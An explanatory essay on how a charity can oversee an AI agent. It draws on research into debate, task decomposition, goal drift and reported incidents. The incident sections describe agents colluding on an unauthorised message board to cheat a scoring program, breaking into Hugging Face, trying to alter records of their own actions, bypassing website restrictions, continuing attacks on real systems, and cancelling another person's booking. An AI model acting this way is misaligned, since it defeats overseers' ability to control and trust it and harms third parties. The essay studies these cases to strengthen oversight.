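In an AI *debate*, two systems argue opposite sides, narrowing the dispute until a human judge can settle it. For example, one system writes a long program and the other says that one of its functions returns the wrong value. They might end up disagreeing only about which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program. However, a dishonest argument can exploit the way people check parts.

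In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a serious problem they found when testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument so complicated that its fatal error was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, had no solution to it, and thought it might also limit iterated amplification.

Suppose the agent supports the heart drug with 200 claims about cell biology. A specialist knows that similar drugs have all failed, so at least one claim is probably wrong, but the specialist can't tell which. If the specialist has to name the faulty claim, the agent wins the argument. Writing out every step in terms a person can follow may not help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full version could be too long even for an AI to produce.

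*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the error. A *prover* splits a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. The specialist could therefore doubt many of the agent's claims a little without proving any of them wrong.

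Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation as the prover. The method also rejects some correct arguments, because a prover can rely on winning only if the argument is *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion.

Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only about a 37% chance. Nobody can judge claims about cell biology precisely enough to tell 99% from 99.9%. Suppose instead that the conclusion needs at least three of five independent trials to be right. If each trial's chance of being right falls from 90% to 89%, the conclusion's chance falls only from 99.1% to 98.9%. The agent should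 therefore look for several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain.

This is a mathematical result, not a test with people. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by that version's definition of stability.

### Sending the hard parts to people

Two studies in 2026 tested whether people could help a model by answering the parts it was unsure about. In May, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answer them and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. People had to answer any subtask rated below 0.8, and the model combined all the answers. The researchers used only questions on which the model had been least confident, and compared the results with those of people working alone:

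| Questions | People alone | With subtasks | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 45% | 55% | 49% |
| QuALITY (reading long stories) | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0% | 18% | 33% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 28% | 26% | 23% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 50% | 8% | 21% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 57% | 0% | 4% |
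| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

The largest gain, 25 points on QuALITY, is weak evidence that people can judge parts well, because the model answered nearly all the subtasks itself. The model also scored 62.5% without any help. FACTS Search is better evidence, because people answered about half the subtasks and the combined result beat both people alone (45%) and the model alone (30%). Its questions required several separate facts, which people could look up one at a time.

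Deception questions were about whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. In one, an assistant supposedly teaching gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away, but none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments. The model answered all of them confidently, so nobody else saw them.

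The paper's introduction says that subtasks made no difference on deception, but its detailed results show that every answer was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the model sometimes answered every part confidently, sent nothing to a person, and still got the whole question wrong.

The samples are very small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 16 QuALITY questions and 17 deception questions across all three sets. The gain on QuALITY would then be only four questions. The participants weren't specialists, and the study used one model. But a larger sample wouldn't fix the fault in the gardening example, because no number of correct answers about weeds can reveal a malicious link.

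### Higher accuracy, fewer corrections

In October, Shi and colleagues tested an improved version with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. Gemini 3 Flash had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. The model answered each subtask several times and filled in the answer if its attempts mostly agreed. Raters could change those answers and had to answer the remaining subtasks themselves. The model then split the unresolved parts again or combined the answers for the rater to review. The committee's answer was the most common answer from three raters.

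Committee accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with subtasks. But on questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The reported percentages imply these approximate results for every 1,000 questions:

| | Questions | Committee right without help | Committee right with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 634 | 493 | 565 |
| Model wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |
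| **All** | **1,000** | **625** | **645** |

If the committee's job is to catch the model's mistakes, the second row matters most. The subtasks made the committee more accurate overall, but they reduced the number of mistakes it could have corrected, from 132 to 80.

This is probably because raters were mostly reviewing the model's answers. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks. A model that makes the same mistake every time also looks confident under this method, so some of its most persistent errors would reach raters as suggested answers.

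For one question, raters had to identify which of two replies a user had preferred. Without help, all three raters chose the right one. With help, each saw subquestions that the model had already answered, such as which reply gave "more empathetic and detailed validation". Those answers favoured the wrong reply, and all three raters chose it. They took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for raters working alone, so the extra time didn't prevent the mistake.

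Stating the objective may have fixed the problem with deception questions. Both studies used SHADE-Arena. In the October study, individual raters' accuracy on it rose from 56% unaided to 69% with subtasks, instead of falling to zero. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and Xu and colleagues tested only the questions on which their model was least confident.

The October study is much larger but has its own weaknesses. Different people worked with and without subtasks, and the records don't show that the researchers assigned them at random, so some of the difference could come from the raters. The researchers also classified questions by whether the model's answer was right when it worked alone, but that answer sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. For CulturalBench and the factual questions, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not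 when it helped raters. Only one model provided subtasks, and the raters weren't specialists.

Both studies found it hard to identify the questions the model gets wrong, which makes it hard to send people only those questions and let them answer unaided. On deception questions, Xu and colleagues' model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the person's answer and the model's was 0.3 points less accurate on average than always using whichever source was better overall.

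### When good parts make a bad whole

Even if people could judge every part correctly, the agent could still combine the parts badly. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to book a restaurant everyone in a group will like. Its three subtasks are to ask a person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. A sensible agent asks everyone, finds one restaurant they all like and books it, while a badly designed one books every restaurant anyone mentions and only then looks for one that suits everybody.

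If six people each name four restaurants they like, and one restaurant is on every list, the bad version makes 24 bookings instead of one. Each subtask works as it should. Both versions would pass a test that checks only whether the group has a table at a suitable restaurant.

In one proposal for overseeing AI systems more capable than people, a powerful planner would split hard tasks into subtasks that a human-level AI could solve and judge. Developers would keep retraining the human-level AI as people's values changed. Nobody could fully judge the complete solution, so the proposal relies on the assumption that a planner that learns from well-judged parts will also combine them in ways people want. Mai and colleagues call this *part-to-complete generalisation*. They think it is likely to hold to some extent, but they haven't tested it.

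They suggest three ways to make it more likely:

- **Limit how the planner can combine parts.** A rule against one loop inside another would have prevented the extra bookings, because the bad version goes through every restaurant for every person. The drawback is that such a rule could also prevent useful plans.
- **Don't make the parts too simple.** If every part is trivial, the difficult decisions move into the combination, where nobody judges them. Contract-first decomposition, which keeps splitting until someone can check each part, could make this worse.
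- **Have the human-level AI judge a summary of the complete solution.** "Booked 24 tables, then chose one" would reveal the problem. "Found a restaurant everyone likes" would hide it, so the summary has to include what the agent did along the way.

### Overseeing the charity's agent

The charity can use subtasks for questions that break into separate facts. A staff member who can't assess a whole review of the heart drug can still check what dose a trial used or how many patients dropped out. But to judge the agent's own conduct, someone should read a continuous stretch of its records and ask whether it is doing anything the charity would object to. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for deception, which is to show the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

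Reviewers should form a view before they see the agent's. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach, as well as showing people the evidence without the model's conclusion. The charity could give a cancer nurse the scans and symptom records from the trial, ask whether the patients seem better off, and only then show the nurse the agent's claim that the drug works. The charity should also pick some of the work for review at random, since the agent may be as confident about its mistakes as about its correct work.

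Somebody also has to check how the parts fit together. Suppose the agent's subgoals are to find hospitals that could run the trial, reserve a place with a £10,000 deposit, and choose the best hospital. If it reserves places at eight hospitals before choosing, it spends £80,000 on deposits instead of £10,000. A satisfaction argument might not reveal this problem, because the subgoals still achieve the goal. A one-page timeline of payments and commitments would make the extra spending obvious.

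The charity can test whether its reviewers are useful by planting a known mistake in each of 20 reports, then having one group of reviewers check them with the agent's help and a similar group check them without it. If the unaided group finds seven mistakes and the aided group finds four, the help is making oversight worse, even if the aided reviewers work faster and agree with the agent more often. Twenty reports are too few for a precise comparison, so the charity should repeat the test with new mistakes, including some that can be found only by reading several reports together.

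## Keeping the work tied to the mandate

Reviewers can approve every report from the charity's agent while the programme gradually stops serving the charity's goal. The split into subgoals may have been sound when the trustees approved it, but developing a treatment takes years. In that time the facts change, one agent takes over from another, and the reasons for each subgoal get lost.

### How a sound split goes wrong

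An agent can start to treat a subgoal as an end in itself, which some researchers call *intrinsification*. For example, an agent that needs 20 tissue samples to find out which mutation predicts a response to the heart drug might keep collecting after it has 20.

New facts can also make a subgoal pointless or harmful. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes security tests in which Anthropic told its agents that they were in a simulation but mistakenly gave them access to real systems. One model noticed signs that it was on the open internet, reasoned that the systems could still be part of the exercise, and kept attacking. Anthropic later edited the record of one such incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. In some cases the models tried to stop. They kept to their assigned exercises throughout, but their mistake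 was to continue a task after the reason for allowing it no longer applied.

Handovers cause a different problem, because each one tends to shorten the instruction:

| Handover | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Trustees to the agent | Find out whether the heart drug helps adults whose bone tumour has come back, without delaying anyone's standard treatment |
| Agent to a subagent | Enrol 20 adults with this tumour by June |
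| Subagent to another subagent | Get 20 signed consent forms by June |

The last subagent could succeed by pressuring people to sign when they would be better off having chemotherapy. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) points out that whoever assigns a subtask may not be the principal, and that a system can behave correctly at each step and still end up acting outside its mandate.

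Finally, an agent may depart from its instruction even though nobody has changed the instruction and no new fact justifies the departure. Researchers call this *goal drift* and have measured it in experiments.

### Measuring goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents run a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals, so every purchase showed which one the agent was following. The researchers tested four models, with 20 runs of each version of the experiment.

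In one version, the agent received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of competitors' success, all favouring the other goal. None of the messages told it to change its goal. The researchers measured drift as how much less of the budget went into the right stocks than in a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. Agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the instructions added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal", drift nearly disappeared.

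Another version tested whether a subgoal could replace the original goal. The agent first had to make money until the fund met a set target, then return to cutting emissions. The longer it had spent making money, the more it tended to drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

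All four models were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. The charity's agent could make the same mistake when it has enough tissue samples. It might put all its new money into the trial but keep paying for freezers and a courier it no longer needs, which someone who looked only at its new decisions would miss.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it went away when they replaced the money-making phase with one token repeated to the same length, so the agents' distance from their instructions was probably not the main cause. When the researchers instead filled that phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

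### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 rounds.

The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and usually went further. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reason before they answer typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the instructions.

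Some of this drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently when the instructions said that the budget included stocks the fund already owned, and did worse when they left this out. So if the charity changes its plan, it should say what to do about existing contracts as well as new spending.

An agent can also miss a change to its mandate. Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the agent's instructions partway through a run without sending a message about it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal. So if the trustees change the goal, they should announce it and ask the agent which parts of its plan will change. They could also start a new agent from the current mandate, a list of commitments and the evidence so far, instead of its predecessor's full record. This might stop it from copying old habits,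 but it could miss details that are only in the full record.

These experiments count every departure from the instructions as drift, which isn't always fair to the agent. Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where the agents' goal was to put insured patients first but they faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Many people would want an agent to question that goal. It should do so openly, though, because the hospital can't correct the effects of a rule it doesn't know the agent is following.

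Both studies used simple simulations with two opposed goals, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their scores are little help in estimating how often the charity's agent would drift. The findings about old commitments and takeovers are more useful because they show where to check for drift.

### Breaking into another company to pass a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Decoder reported OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

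In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their reasoning was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They wrongly expected the program to disqualify them for obvious cheating.

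The attack was several steps away from the assigned task:

| Subgoal | What it was for | Did the task allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the assigned problem | To pass the test | Yes |
| Cheat | To get an answer without solving the problem as intended | No |
| Hide the cheating | To avoid disqualification | No |
| Learn how the scoring program works | To hide the cheating | No |
| Break into Hugging Face | To learn how the scoring program works | No |

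Each subgoal was meant to help with the one above it, so an overseer who checked only whether each step helped could have approved the whole chain, including the attack. The overseer also has to check whether the mandate allows each step. Here it didn't allow the second step, which came long before anyone outside OpenAI was affected. The agent that started the message board had decided that its task couldn't be solved legitimately, and it should have reported that and stopped.

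Some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn about the scoring. They gave up the task that the cheating was supposed to help them complete, which looks a lot like a subgoal becoming an end in itself.

Zhu thinks the agents sought access and resources to solve the test, and the case doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake. The 700 agents were reading each other's messages, so they didn't decide to attack independently. Most of the activity came from one internal model, which the investigators called "highly persistent", in a test where breaking into software was the assigned work. The investigation covered one week and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not give their real reasons. It therefore can't show how likely an agent is to do something similar while reviewing cancer trials.

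### Working around restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes smaller oversteps closer to the charity's everyday work. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than its earlier security incidents. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

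These cases show that an agent can exceed its mandate without a long chain of subgoals. Suppose the charity's agent needs the results of an old trial and finds them behind a paywall. Its job includes reading the results but not bypassing the paywall. If it does so anyway, it hasn't forgotten what the charity wants, so asking it to restate its goal wouldn't reveal the problem.

Anthropic's examples don't show how common such behaviour is, and the company left out details to protect the organisations involved. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety document, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of responses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI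 Security Institute. The two rates aren't comparable, because the test was a hacking exercise in which the model had internet access and the usual security safeguards were turned off, and because a run contains many responses.

Even a very small chance that an agent will get around a restriction matters in long work. If the chance were 0.01% in each response, and independent across responses, the agent would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 responses.

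### Limits on delegated authority

An agent can't give a subagent authority the agent doesn't have. Zhu describes an Australian user who asked an AI assistant to move them up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant cancelled someone else's booking. The user hadn't asked for this and couldn't have authorized it, because they had no right to cancel another person's booking.

A subagent should usually have much less authority than the agent that delegates to it. This follows from "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access it needs for its task), the first agent-safety principle in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Tomašev and colleagues add that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to an outsider, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting it.

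The charity should also be able to take authority back. Ferreira distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends an agent's right to act for the principal, from shutting the agent down. Different organisations may hold these powers, as when the charity sets the mandate but a software company runs the agent. If the trustees cancel the tissue collection, every subagent working on it should lose its access and budget, even if the software company keeps them running for other customers.

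Each subgoal should come with its reason and its limits, so that they survive every handover. The instruction to enrol patients could look like this:

| | Instruction to the subagent |
|---|---|
| Task | Enrol 20 adults whose bone tumour has come back after surgery |
| Reason | To find out whether the heart drug helps them |
| Limits | Nobody delays standard treatment; only the hospital sees patients' names |
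| Stop when | 20 patients have enrolled, or the trial is cancelled |
| If blocked | Report what blocked you and which permitted options remain |

A subagent that knows the reason for its task can notice when the task no longer serves that purpose. For example, it could warn the agent that the only patients willing to enrol are too ill to complete the trial. The limits still have to be explicit, because a subagent that knows only the reason may decide that a good cause justifies breaking a rule.

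The "if blocked" line follows a rule in Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

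An agent should keep trying when it meets an obstacle, but it shouldn't bypass a restriction. If a hospital's website is down, the agent can try again tomorrow or phone. If the hospital won't release records without patients' consent, the agent can ask the hospital to seek that consent, but it shouldn't look for another way to get the records. When it can't tell whether something is a restriction, it should ask whoever is responsible. The charity also has to accept an honest "I couldn't do this" as a result, or it will give the agent a reason to get around restrictions.

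Written rules work better with controls that the agent can't change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Similarly, the charity could have its bank reject payments to unapproved suppliers. Zhu also recommends inspecting an agent's plan in advance, because it is hard to predict every bad idea but easy to object to "cancel somebody else's booking" when you see it. This helps only if the agent includes that step in the plan.

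### When to revise the split

The agent should reconsider how it has split the goal when an assumption turns out to be wrong, somebody else solves part of the problem, a part needs far more resources than expected, or the trustees change their minds. It should also do this at every stage gate, even if nothing seems wrong, because gradual drift may not involve any single event that would prompt a review.

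For each part, the agent can ask whether it would start that work today. Suppose it has spent £40,000 on a £50,000 survey to find patients with the bone tumour when a national registry offers the same list for free. The agent should stop the survey, because spending the last £10,000 would add almost nothing. If the registry charged £15,000, finishing the survey would be cheaper. The £40,000 doesn't affect either decision, since the charity can't get it back.

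The agent can change how it does the work, but the trustees should approve changes to what the work is for, who benefits, or which risks the charity takes:

| Proposed change | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use another approved laboratory at the same price | The agent | Only the method changes |
| Stop a test that another group has already done | The agent, which then tells the trustees | The goal no longer needs the test |
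| Admit patients aged 16 and 17 to the trial | The trustees, then the ethics committee | It changes whom the programme serves |
| Count five responses in 20 patients as a success instead of six | The trustees, with medical advice | It changes the test of success |
| Sign a £100,000 contract that the charity can't cancel | The trustees | Nobody can undo it |
| Let a subagent see patients' names | Nobody, unless the trustees change the limit and patients consent | It breaks a promise to patients |

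Several small changes can add up to a large one. If the agent switches to a hospital that treats younger patients, then to a shorter questionnaire, and then to an earlier final scan, the trial may no longer answer the original question. The agent should therefore compare each revision with the plan the trustees approved, as well as with the previous version.

### A progress report for the charity

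A progress report should let the trustees see whether the plan still serves the mandate. Besides the completed tasks, it has to cover what the agent dropped and which assumptions changed. Nine months into the heart drug trial, it might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Progress report, month 9 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Within five years, adults whose bone tumour has come back after surgery can get an approved drug that helps them |
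| Done | The ethics committee approved the trial, and the manufacturer delivered the drug |
| Under way | 11 of 20 patients have enrolled and 8 have had treatment. Tumours shrank in 2 of the 5 patients scanned so far, which is too few to judge the drug |
| Dropped | A £20,000 laboratory test of a backup drug. Another group published the same test and the drug failed. We had spent £5,000 and cancelled the rest |
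| Assumptions changed | We expected to enrol everyone by month 12. At the current rate it will take until month 14, because many patients start chemotherapy first |
| Blocked | One hospital refused to share records without patients' consent. We stopped and asked it to write to its patients |
| Money | Spent: £225,000 of £400,000. Needed to finish the trial: £150,000. Unallocated: £25,000 |
| Decision needed | Should we admit patients aged 16 and 17? Enrolment would be faster, but your goal covers only adults. We recommend keeping to adults |
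| Would we choose this plan today? | Yes, but we no longer have a backup drug. If fewer than 6 of the 20 patients respond, we will recommend stopping |

The trustees can read this in a few minutes, and most of them will probably look first at the decision. They should also look at the dropped test. Cancelling it was reasonable, but the whole programme now depends on one drug.

Since the agent writes the report, the trustees also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goals at the end of some runs, and the answers matched their behaviour fairly well, so asking is an easy check. But Menon and colleagues found that some models identified the right goal and still failed to follow it. In the Hugging Face case, agents tried to alter records of their own actions, though the investigators didn't see them succeed in changing the original copies.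 The charity should therefore get payment records directly from its bank and enrolment figures directly from the hospitals.

### How often to ask for approval

Frequent reviews take up staff time, while infrequent ones let an agent waste more money before anyone notices. A simple model shows how to balance the two. Suppose a review costs c, the agent spends s a week, and there is a small chance d each week that it starts to drift. If the charity reviews the work every n weeks, drift that starts between reviews lasts for n/2 weeks on average. If all spending during drift is wasted, the weekly cost is about

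c/n + d · s · n/2

This is lowest when n = √(2c / (d · s)). If a review costs £450, the agent spends £5,000 a week and the weekly chance of drift is 2%, the best interval is three weeks:

| Time between reviews | Reviews, per week | Waste from drift, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | £450 | £50 | £500 |
| 3 weeks | £150 | £150 | £300 |
| 6 weeks | £75 | £300 | £375 |
| 12 weeks | £38 | £600 | £638 |

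The chance of drift is a guess, but the best interval isn't very sensitive to it. If drift were four times as likely, the interval would only halve, to a week and a half.

In the model, every review catches the problem. If weekly reviews make the staff so tired that they miss the problem half the time, drift lasts an average of 1.5 weeks instead of half a week, and the weekly total rises from £500 to £600. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar limit on how many workers one person can supervise well, which management researchers call the *span of control*. A charity with 30 subagents and two members of staff may need to run fewer subagents rather than hold more reviews.

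A fixed review schedule also can't protect the charity from irreversible mistakes. If the agent reveals a patient's name on Monday, a review on Friday comes too late. The agent should get approval in advance for irreversible steps and changes to the mandate, and report on routine work every few weeks. For the heart drug trial, the trustees might get only five or six approval requests a year, so they would have time to read each one properly.
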